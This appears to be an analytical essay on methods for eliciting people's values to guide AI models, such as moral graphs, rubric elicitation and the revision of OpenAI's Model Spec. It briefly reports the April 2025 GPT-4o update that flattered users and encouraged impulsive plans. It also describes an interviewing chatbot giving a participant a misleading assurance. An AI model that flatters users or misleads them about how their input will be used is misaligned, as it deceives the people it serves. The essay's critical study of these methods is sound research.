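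To identify values, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviews each participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its response. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values narrowly, as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend may want one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because she cherishes it for its own sake.

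More precisely, they define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. An attentional policy is a criterion a person pays attention to when making a choice. It is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well, not just a means to something else.

Few people talk about their values like this, so the chatbot asks about similar choices, the good that a rule protects, episodes from the participant's life, or people the participant admires. Suppose the message comes from the man who wants his ex-partner's address, and the respondent types "never withhold relevant information." The chatbot asks when she last saw someone live by that rule. She describes a doctor who explained a drug's side effects and left the decision to her. She adds that she would also check how quickly the assistant can find the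 information. The chatbot drops the speed as merely instrumental and writes a values card:

> **Informed Choice**
>
> Give people what they need to make their own decisions.
>
> - FACTS that would change what the person decides
> - OPTIONS the person did not know they had
> - DOUBTS about the facts that the person would want to hear

A values card is much more specific than a single word. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be labeled "honesty". One is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another is about how a listener might misunderstand, and the third is about whether the words feel true to the speaker.

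Before the respondent sees her card, software checks whether an equivalent one already exists. It finds cards with similar attentional policies, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards count as duplicates only if people who followed them would pay attention to exactly the same things, and a person who produced one would feel the other fully captured what they care about. If it finds a match, the respondent sees the existing card instead of her own and says how well it represents her.

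In the trial, 97 percent of the 500 participants arrived at a card, but the graph has only 85 cards. If each participant contributed one, about 400 people ended up with a card that the chatbot first wrote for someone else. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95 percent felt their merged card represented them well, though people sometimes accept views as their own that they never held.

### Judging which value is wiser

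Developers who have a set of values cards still need a way to choose which one a model should follow. Klingefjord and colleagues object that picking the most popular card ignores differences of context and cuts off moral learning. They want to know which values people arrive at as they become wiser.

They define wisdom as a relation between two values. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. This might be because A clarified what was important about B or balanced B with other things that matter.

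Participants judge stories about other people rather than applying this definition to their own lives. GPT-4 groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other, works out what two of them have in common, and writes a story about someone who moved from one to the other. Each participant reads three stories alongside the cards and says whether the person in each became wiser, or answers "not sure."

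In one story, the narrator used to rely on discipline and routine but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of eager research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity was a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow. Participants' votes on such stories help decide how ChatGPT should advise the parent of the boy who won't do his homework.

The story favors one conclusion, but GPT-4 could just as easily write the opposite story, in which an amateur astronomer drops one hobby after another until a fixed routine helps her finish something. A researcher could separate the merits of curiosity from the persuasiveness of the story by showing half of the participants the opposite story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real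 changes of mind from users' conversations.

The votes become links in a moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues define it as

G = (S, C, U, V, E),

where S is the set of scenarios, such as the message about the abortion, and C the set of moral contexts, which are short descriptions such as "when advising someone in distress". U is the set of participants, V the set of values cards, and E the set of directed links, or edges. Each link records that people consider one value wiser than another in a given context. In the finished graph, a link exists if a majority of voters agreed.

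*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, from October 2023, adds that the answers had to vary little for a link to be kept. Of 71 potential links with enough votes, disagreement about the direction eliminated only two. The institute presents this as evidence that people agree about values more than they think. But participants voted only on pairs that GPT-4 had selected as plausible gains in wisdom, and they read a story in favor of each, so the design would tend to produce a high rate of agreement.

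### A graph with four cards

Suppose three more cards emerge from interviews about the ex-partner's address:

- Patient Listening attends to what the caller is going through.
- Care for the Absent attends to people outside the conversation whom the answer could hurt.
- Safe Contact attends to ways for the caller to reach someone that leave her free not to reply.

Twenty participants vote on each of four stories, all for the context "when a user asks where another person lives". The counts are invented.

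| Story moves from | to | Wiser | Not wiser | Not sure | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Choice | Care for the Absent | 18 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Patient Listening | Care for the Absent | 16 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Care for the Absent | Safe Contact | 13 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Informed Choice | Patient Listening | 9 | 7 | 4 | No |

If we count votes, Care for the Absent wins easily, with 34 "wiser" votes to Safe Contact's 13. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, an algorithm that Larry Page, Sergey Brin and colleagues developed to rank web pages. A link from a highly ranked card is worth more than a link from a card that ranks low. The score of card v is

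R(v) = (1 − d)/n + d · Σ R(u)/L(u),

where n is the number of cards, the sum covers every card u that has a link to v, and L(u) is the number of links that leave u. The constant d is usually 0.85. Safe Contact has no outgoing link, so the usual convention treats it as if it linked to all four cards.

Each card therefore gets a basic score of 0.125, the sum of 0.15/4 from the first term and 0.85 · R(Safe Contact)/4 from Safe Contact. Informed Choice and Patient Listening get nothing more. Care for the Absent also receives 0.85 · (0.125 + 0.125) from those two, for a total of 0.338. Safe Contact also receives 0.85 · 0.338 from Care for the Absent.

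| Card | "Wiser" votes | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Contact | 13 | **0.412** |
| Care for the Absent | **34** | 0.338 |
| Patient Listening | 9 | 0.125 |
| Informed Choice | 0 | 0.125 |

The difference would affect what a model does. Care for the Absent and Safe Contact both support refusing to give out the address, but Safe Contact also supports offering to pass on a message.

PageRank lets votes build on one another. The people who preferred Care for the Absent to Informed Choice also raised Safe Contact's score, although they may never have seen that card. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a unique job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and then following the chain of recommendations. The method assumes that these judgments carry over from one step to the next. The researchers say this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more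 research.

Small changes can also reverse the result. If three of the 13 people who voted for Safe Contact had answered "not sure", there would have been no majority and no link, and Care for the Absent would have won with a score of 0.474. The same would have happened if GPT-4 had never proposed that pair. Since each participant reads only three stories, GPT-4's choice of pairs matters a great deal.

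### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The finished graph had 100 links. In a survey afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, 70.3 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 percent had gained respect for the other participants.

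The researchers also report that 89 percent considered the result fair, but they describe this figure in several ways. According to the main text, participants saw their own card next to two neighbors in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 percent agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. The abstract says that 89 percent thought the whole graph was fair. In an appendix, the figure is the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) says that 89 percent found both the process and the output fair.

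These claims are different, because a participant may accept that her card lost fairly, as voters accept an election result, and still think it was the wiser one. Going by the main text, which describes the survey question in the most detail, the answers support only the claim about the position of a person's own card.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies with 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. The earlier project Collective Constitutional AI had used Pol.is to gather public input for a chatbot's constitution. The researchers repeated that project's request for chatbot rules in one study and asked about the message from the Christian girl in the other. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant.

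The comparison shows that people preferred the interview, but not why. Interview participants talked with a chatbot that asked about their lives and thanked them for their answers, while Pol.is participants mostly voted on strangers' comments. In the abortion study, the first 25 comments were opening messages from the interviews, so people were voting on the raw slogans that the interview is meant to replace. A fairer test would have one group vote on finished cards without an interview, or would interview people and then count votes instead of building a graph.

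### Are the values better?

Participants' satisfaction is useful if a developer wants people to accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wise. The participants had not used a model that followed the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute made this point itself in 2023 and expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

Klingefjord and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the graph brings expert knowledge to the top. They used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had considered or had an abortion. These conversations produced 20 different cards. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22 percent of the conversations, or about 13 people. As the researchers added more participants' votes, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a ranking by votes.

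The researchers hoped for this pattern, but it concerns one card in one scenario. The paper doesn't report whether Informed Autonomy was equally common among participants without relevant experience. If it was, the card's rise has little to do with expertise. The other 19 cards also came from women with relevant experience, so whether a card succeeded or failed, the result could be attributed to experts.

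Participants saw a mixture of cards from three scenarios and selected the ones they thought wise for their own scenario. They chose 38.2 percent of the cards from that scenario and 38.3 percent of the cards from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the cards generalize across scenarios, but it could also mean that the cards are too general. A card that seems equally suitable for a discussion of riot weapons and for a girl considering an abortion may not give a model much specific guidance on either. The software had also selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own, which would make differences between scenarios harder to see.

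Researchers could test whether the ranking finds better values by having people compare responses based on the PageRank winner with responses based on the most popular card, without telling them which is which. The judges should include people the responses would affect, such as the ex-partner as well as the caller.

### Does the process reconcile people's values?

Klingefjord and colleagues explain in four ways how they could build a coherent graph on a topic such as abortion:

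- Many conflicts disappear because one side has stated a slogan, and the value behind it does not conflict with the other side's.
- Some people are thinking of different contexts, and each value is right for its own.
- When two values really do clash, participants may agree that a third one balances them.
- If none of this works, the researchers leave the conflict out of the graph, which happened about 4 percent of the time.

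The 2023 report gives examples of agreement between Republicans and Democrats, who tended to produce slightly different values but often agreed that some third value was wiser than either. This agreement is valuable if it reflects their considered views, but it could also mean that the cards no longer contain what they disagreed about.

One published interview suggests that this can happen. A Christian participant first wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The chatbot asked about her own experience, and she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

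She agreed, but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She objected again, and the chatbot asked her to consider only her own interactions with ChatGPT. She answered that the card was right, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

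The card in the transcript contains neither her restriction nor her belief that abortion kills a child. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the project aimed to build one graph from everyone's values, and the 2023 report describes the goal as a single model for all. The winning value in her part of the graph is "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Someone who thinks abortion is murder could endorse that value for most decisions and still reject the advice it leads to about abortion.

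Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because the card is less ideological than the opening message. They define an ideological statement as one meant to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. They also had a language model rate how ideological participants' first messages were. The ratings didn't correlate with how well people felt their values expressed what they cared about, so people who started with slogans did not, on the whole, feel that the chatbot had tricked them. But the chatbot didn't have to leave out the child to meet the definition of a value. "The life that an abortion would end" is something a person can attend to for its own sake, and a different interviewer might have put it on the card.

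The procedure also leaves the conflict among a respondent's own answers unresolved. The Informed Choice card omits both the word "never" and the refusal to give out the address. The graph could help because it attaches values to contexts. A link to Care for the Absent for questions about where someone lives would have much the same effect as the exception for people at risk, while Informed Choice can still apply to the patient who asks about side effects.

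But nobody shows the respondent that her rule and her refusal conflict, or asks which she would give up. She may never read the story that connects the two cards. Other participants then settle the conflict by majority vote, which is neither respondent revision nor analyst repair. The researchers did make one analyst repair. When they combined the results, they ignored the links in a small cycle they had found in the graph.

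Klingefjord and colleagues concede that some conflicts are about power, with a winner and a loser, and that their method cannot resolve these. They expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the moral graph, and suggest handling them with separate models for different groups or an ordinary vote. But the graph will not show a conflict that disappears during the interviews.

### Thick models of value

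*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the approach from chatbots to markets, companies and governments. Edelman and colleagues argue that institutions lose information about what people care about as they pass it along. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation system, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for investors. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or a norm and record how values relate to one another. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they talk about.

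The paper contrasts thick models with two common alternatives. Preference orderings, like preference data, leave out people's reasons, so they can't show whether a choice came from ambition or social pressure. Plain text, such as a constitutional principle that an AI should "be helpful", leaves the AI to work out what the words require in each case. Values cards and moral graphs are the paper's main example of a thick model, because a card has a fixed format and a link in the graph has to represent an improvement.

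They argue that any procedure for eliciting values needs some theory of value, because a researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons and has to choose among them. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to know that choices between telling the truth and being kind are informative. A researcher who looks for contradictions in someone's answers also needs such a theory.

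Some of the paper's other objections to plain text also apply to values cards. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people describe their values in a long dialogue with an AI system, researchers may not be able to tell the users' own preferences from suggestions they merely accepted. A values card also comes from a dialogue with an AI system, which writes the card. Cards are still text, so a language model has to interpret phrases such as "feelings of loyalty". A card gives the model more detail than a single word would, but does not guarantee that the model will apply it consistently.

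The comparison with a grammar also understates how much the interview shapes what people say. A grammar lets people call abortion murder, but the interview turned that claim into a card about religious observance. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation when an AI agent helps people think through decisions about values. Researchers would have to answer that question for the interviewing chatbot before they could rely on its cards.

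### Has anyone trained a model on a moral graph?

Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train a model on a moral graph. A developer could identify the moral context at each point in a conversation, look up the highest-ranking card for that context, and have annotators or a language model rate possible responses by how well they follow the card. Or the developer could turn the graph's links into preference data, in which responses based on the wiser value are preferred, and train a reward model on that data. In the address example, a response that offers to pass on a message would then rank above a bare refusal.

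The 2024 paper includes a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take Ritalin, in which one of the researchers talks to a version of GPT-4 that looks up cards from the moral graph and uses them in its replies. This shows that a model can use the cards as instructions, but the researchers didn't train the model on them. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it.

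In *Wise AI*, the project's funding page, Klingefjord promised an open model, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper, and warned that a useful graph might have to be larger than expected. The page's final report says only that the money came from other sources, and refers readers to the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter. The institute's list of projects describes the planned graph as "synthetic", which suggests that a language model would generate much of it.

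In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released a related model, *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model that marks which values inspired each part of its response. A language model created the training data by identifying what would be important to attend to in the situation behind each user's question, then writing a response accordingly. The format comes from the values cards, but the documentation does not mention the 500 participants or their votes, and no paper accompanies the model.

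*Full-Stack Alignment* does not report a model trained on the participants' graph either. Edelman and colleagues say that the winning values "could" guide ChatGPT's responses, but that this last step is not part of Moral Graph Elicitation. They leave open whether the method can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations, and whether the elicited values can reliably guide an AI agent as users would want.

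## What happens when people write criteria while judging examples?

Participants in the moral graph trial never saw a response that followed their values card. Other researchers ask people to write criteria for a good response while looking at actual responses. Each criterion is a narrow principle that may apply to only one prompt, and researchers call a list of criteria a rubric. When the same person writes the criteria and judges the responses, researchers can see where the criteria and judgments conflict, but few of these methods ask the person to resolve the conflict.

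### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied how software developers check a language model's output. In their tool, EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria that the user can edit or replace. The user then gives some outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down while GPT-4 writes several automatic tests for each criterion. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the test that agrees best with the user's grades.

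The researchers recruited nine practitioners through Twitter and watched each of them use the tool for up to 40 minutes. The standard task was to check lists of well-known people and things that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for the way people change their grading criteria as they grade outputs.

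They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. People don't think of some kinds of failure until they see one, and a criterion can seem clear until an output is borderline. One participant, for example, had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike". Grading a few outputs first helps, but participants who did so still refined their criteria later and sometimes changed earlier grades. Another participant twice admitted to giving a bad grade only to be consistent with previous ones. Rawls would exclude such a verdict because he bans judgments made by consciously applying principles.

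A study of nine experienced developers doing a routine task can show that criteria drift, but not how common drift is or whether it would stop with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it would stop, since participants adapted their criteria to whatever the model produced. This adaptation is also a concern, because the participants who relaxed "all" to "most" in their rule about proper nouns may have realized that it was too strict, or they may just have got used to the model's mistakes. The difference hardly matters for proper nouns, but a respondent who reads 50 replies in which an assistant gives out addresses might come to think that a stern warning to the caller is enough. A researcher could test for this effect by giving half of the raters outputs from a worse model and comparing the two groups' final criteria.

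### How CoVal collects and scores criteria

OpenAI researchers collected criteria and verdicts together on contested questions. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe a dataset from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, based on the prompts from a public survey that OpenAI ran in August 2025. They built it as follows:

1. They start from artificial prompts on which people's values differ, such as whether universal basic income would help the US economy. The prompts cover principles in the Model Spec, OpenAI's specification for its models, that people could reasonably dispute.
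2. For each prompt, a model generates different views of the ideal answer and writes responses that reflect them. The researchers select four at random.
3. Each participant ranks the four responses. The records also contain written reasons. One participant rejected two responses about eating beef because they imposed an opinion.
4. The participant then rates six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and can write and rate others. Nobody else sees or rates the criteria a participant writes.
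5. Language models remove criteria that are unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, which left around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

In the last step, an analyst repairs or discards criteria. One discarded criterion was "be neutral and take a position on one side". Its writer may have wanted the model to present both sides fairly before reaching a conclusion, but the procedure did not include asking them.

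The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. The researchers used a language model to help produce the core version, which has at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the response to state a clear moral objection and also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core version includes neither criterion. Its criteria for this prompt are that the response should warn of legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage job advertisements for men only.

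To score a response y with the full version, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies:

S(y) = ( Σ rᵢ · nᵢ^(1/4) ) / (highest achievable total),

where rᵢ is the average rating of criterion i and nᵢ is the number of people who rated it. Here is how this would work, with invented ratings, for the three replies to the man who wants his ex-partner's address: the one-line refusal (A), the lie with advice about a court (B) and the open refusal with an offer to pass on a message (C).

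| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not give out the address | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Is open about having the address | 6 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Offers another way to reach her (written by one participant) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Score | | | | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Because of the fourth root, having 16 times as many raters only doubles a criterion's weight. One person who writes a criterion and rates it 10 therefore has as much influence as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5. The core version's score is simply the share of its criteria that the response satisfies.

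### Do the scores predict what people prefer?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts. The 982 raters were 685 people from the first study and 297 new ones from 31 countries. For each prompt, they ranked the favorite response from the first study, a version rewritten to meet additional criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. Both new and returning raters preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons.

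The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, with the full version matching 75 percent of pairs and the core version 76 percent. Combined rankings are easier to predict. If 60 percent of people prefer C to B, a score that ranks C higher is wrong for the other 40 percent but still matches the crowd's order.

The criteria evidently contain information about the preferences of people who did not write them. But all three responses were versions of the same answer, and the researchers had rewritten one of them with the criteria in mind. So the test shows more about whether people prefer a response that includes what participants asked for than about whether the scores can be used to choose between opposing views.

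The four original responses did express different views. On these, the scores matched the crowd's preference in only 61 percent of pairs with the full version and 58 percent with the core version, where guessing would match 50 percent. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the later ones, because the responses differed. Still, agreement was this low even though participants had ranked these same responses just before they rated the criteria.

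Hitzig and colleagues don't describe asking participants to resolve such a mismatch. The respondent could rank B first because she thinks a lie will keep the caller away, then give openness a 10, and nobody would tell her that her own criteria favor C. We can't infer from the 61 percent how often this happened, because combining many people's ratings can produce mismatches even if each person is consistent. A researcher could find out by scoring the four responses with each participant's ratings and comparing the result with that person's ranking.

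### What the scores show about models

Hitzig and colleagues also scored five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The "thinking" models scored higher than their chat counterparts, and an internal model that more often complies with harmful requests scored lowest. Each score is a sum over criteria, so a reader can see which criteria account for a difference. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", GPT-5-Thinking satisfied all four core criteria. GPT-5-Chat missed two, because it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love and did not provide enough conversation starters with a short script. A reader who knew only that people preferred the GPT-5-Thinking response might have concluded that they liked it for being longer.

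The example also shows how much the result depends on who or what checks the criteria. One core criterion requires the response to avoid expressing personal opinions, and another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These are hard to satisfy together, although core criteria should be compatible. GPT-5-Chat got credit for both, but its response doesn't clearly meet the second. It mostly calls for respect and offers sentences with a blank where the parent can fill in the family's belief.

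Language models can be poor at this kind of checking. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion and leaving the response unchanged. The model acting as judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 16.8 percent of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2 percent for responses from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but most would have to be faulty to explain these figures. When a judge responds this little to the criterion, writing the rubric carefully has little effect on the score.

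### Interviews about edge cases

CoVal's participants judged examples that the researchers had prepared. In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model instead makes up questions as it learns about the user. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* with 388 participants on three topics: which online articles they would like to read, what a valid email address looks like, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

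For five minutes, GPT-4 asked participants to judge edge cases or to answer yes-or-no or open-ended questions. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcript or paragraph. In one interview, GPT-4 asked about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed one's family. The participant would probably accept this, but not if the purpose was to get back at the corporation, a condition that a simple "yes" would not have revealed.

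GATE predicted people's answers better than their own written paragraphs did in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewards learning quickly. Its yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, but for stealing bread, where each method had about 30 participants, the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for using GATE on moral questions therefore comes mainly from its results on articles and email addresses.

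People who wrote paragraphs did not always predict their own judgments. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". In the bread task, participants rated how well their answers covered their preferences at 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards.

Li and colleagues treated the later verdict as the correct answer. They told participants not to follow their earlier statements if these did not fit their intuition about a test case. But GPT-4 had only the earlier statements, so a prediction that followed the ".com" rule counted as an error. The experiment gave participants no chance to learn of the conflict and amend the rule, and GPT-4 did not use the verdict on ".edu" for its next prediction.

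### Dialogues that build a personal reward model

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that builds a separate reward model for each person and gives people a chance to reconsider their verdicts. In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo defined "respectful" behavior for a simulated agent that picks apples on a grid with four orchards and owns one of them.

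The user watches a few varied examples of the agent's behavior, says whether each is respectful, and explains why. A language model then predicts which features matter to the user and suggests others. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), the model predicts that the user thinks the agent should stay in its own orchard, and suggests also considering whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples. If the suggestions change the user's mind, the user can judge the first examples again.

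The system then looks for the example it is least certain about, using

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|,

where each p is the probability that the language model gives to that label. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The user judges and explains the most uncertain example. After that, the whole conversation becomes part of the instructions for a language model that labels new behavior on the user's behalf.

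For comparison, Blair and colleagues built reward models without the reflective part of the conversation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on respectful examples and its accuracy on disrespectful ones, so guessing scores 50 percent. The models built with reflection scored 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for those built without it. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The models built with reflection correctly predicted 65 percent of their answers, compared with 53 percent for the others.

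The dialogue may have produced these gains by helping people express what they already thought, or by moving them toward features the system had suggested, which would make their labels easier for it to predict. Participants labeled the test examples after the dialogue, so if it had changed what someone meant by "respectful", a model based on their earlier explanations would be predicting a view they no longer held. Interviews suggest that this happened. Seven participants in the first study broadened their definitions after seeing examples that challenged them, and the system's suggestions led five of them to revise their views.

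Labels without explanations also worked well when people agreed more. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels correctly predicted 79 percent of their other labels. The dialogue needed only six examples, which matters if people's time is scarce. In the orchard study, where people's definitions varied more, the network reached only 59 percent.

Seven of the 21 participants in the first study and one of the nine in the second went back and reconsidered their first examples. This respondent revision depends on users realizing that their view has changed. The system selects examples whose labels are uncertain and does not check the user's answers for contradictions. If contradictory answers remain in the conversation, the language model has to resolve them each time it labels an example.

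### Which gives way, the criterion or the verdict?

More recent methods let the criteria change after the first draft. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that makes criteria drift part of training, adding new criteria by comparing pairs of responses. One of the new criteria was to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", since a model can gain points by listing everything a rubric might reward.

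*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) treats experts' comments on particular passages as the standard. A language model uses the current rubric to predict an expert's comment, and another step compares the prediction with the real one. When they differ, a language model revises the rubric, for instance by narrowing a criterion that is too broad or adding a missing concern. If the rubric included the rule "never withhold relevant information" and an expert objected to a reply that gave out the address, the model could add an exception for people at risk. It might also add an unwarranted exception to fit a careless comment.

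The methods therefore treat the same conflict differently:

| Method | What happens when a criterion and a verdict disagree | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| EvalGen | Automatic tests that fit the grades poorly lose out, and the user can change criteria or grades | The user |
| CoVal | The score follows the criteria, and the rankings serve only as a check | The scoring formula |
| GATE | Predictions follow the interview, and later verdicts only measure the error | The language model |
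| Reflective dialogues | Both can remain in the conversation that defines the reward model | The user, if they notice, or else the language model |
| *Feedback-to-Rubrics* | The criterion changes to fit the expert's comment | The language model |

Hitzig, Li, Blair and their colleagues tested scores and predictions but did not use them to train a final model. If a developer trained on CoVal's scores, the model would learn from the criteria even where participants had ranked the responses differently. In the income experiment by Andersson and colleagues, people more often dropped the principle than the choice, so the developer might be training on criteria that participants would have dropped. Participants may be less likely to drop CoVal's criteria than principles of justice, because they rated the criteria right after seeing the relevant responses.

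The developer could find out by asking the respondent. Once she has rated her criteria, a program can work out which of the four responses best fits them. If that isn't the response she ranked first, the program can show her both and let her change a rating or the ranking, or add a criterion she left out.

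## How are written constitutions for AI models revised after failures?

The people who write a constitution have to cover every conversation a model might have, so they will miss some cases. When the model then behaves badly, someone has to decide what went wrong. They change the text or the training accordingly and test the model again. Suppose an assistant gives a caller his ex-partner's address:

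| Diagnosis | What the developer finds | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the case | The text deals with users but not with people outside the conversation | Add a rule |
| A rule is ambiguous | Readers disagree about whether an address is "relevant information" | Reword the rule or add an example |
| Two rules conflict | One rule requires openness, another requires privacy, and neither has priority | Rank them or add an exception |
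| A rule is wrong | The text clearly requires the assistant to disclose the address | Change the principle |
| The model did not follow the text | The text clearly forbids disclosure | Change the training |

Correcting a wrong rule is the only kind of revision that always changes a constitution's principles. Adding a rule may just spell out what the constitution's writers already believed. Choosing whether openness or privacy takes priority can be a serious moral decision, even if it looks like a minor edit.

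One way to diagnose the failure is to give several careful readers the constitution and the caller's request, without the model's response. If they agree that the assistant should refuse, the training is at fault. If they agree that the constitution requires disclosure and are appalled by that requirement, the rule is wrong. If they disagree about what the constitution requires, it needs clarifying or completing.

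Developers can also stop a behavior from counting as a failure by deleting the rule it broke, which is cheaper than retraining the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) allows this. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the specification, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the text. Goodman would also allow either side to be revised, but not because it was cheaper to change.

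### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override the top-level rules. Users can override some other rules only by asking explicitly, but a hint can be enough to override the weakest defaults, such as those on tone. These levels determine which rule takes priority when rules at different levels conflict, but they may not resolve conflicts between rules at the same level.

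OpenAI lists four usual reasons for updating its Model Spec: problems that the public reports, problems that staff find in development and testing, changes in policy, and new products or capabilities. It tries to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, so some mismatches between the spec and the models are deliberate. Others arise because training can't cover every situation, or because a model gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behaves differently elsewhere.

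OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its other announcements show how much the text has changed. These are the main versions:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | First draft |
| February 12, 2025 | A much longer text, with more freedom on sensitive topics and guidance against flattery |
| September 12, 2025 | Rules for agents (models that take actions in the world) and a new top level of authority |
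| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| August 18, 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers and on false premises, and removal of advice for older models |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values, new guidance on context and oversight, and removal of most style rules |

Most of these changes extend the text to new users, products or dangers, and few replace one moral principle with another. OpenAI also adopted some changes after *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of public opinion. The advice removed in August 2026 was for models that did not reason before answering. For example, OpenAI had told models to show their work on difficult calculations, but later models learned to do this in training.

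The October 2026 version, the most ambitious restatement, names five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI considers these values already present in the earlier text, which it reorganized to explain why the model should act as it does.

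### The sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

The specification already covered this failure, but the model had not followed it. In February 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that OpenAI wanted its models to give honest feedback rather than be "a sponge that doles out praise".

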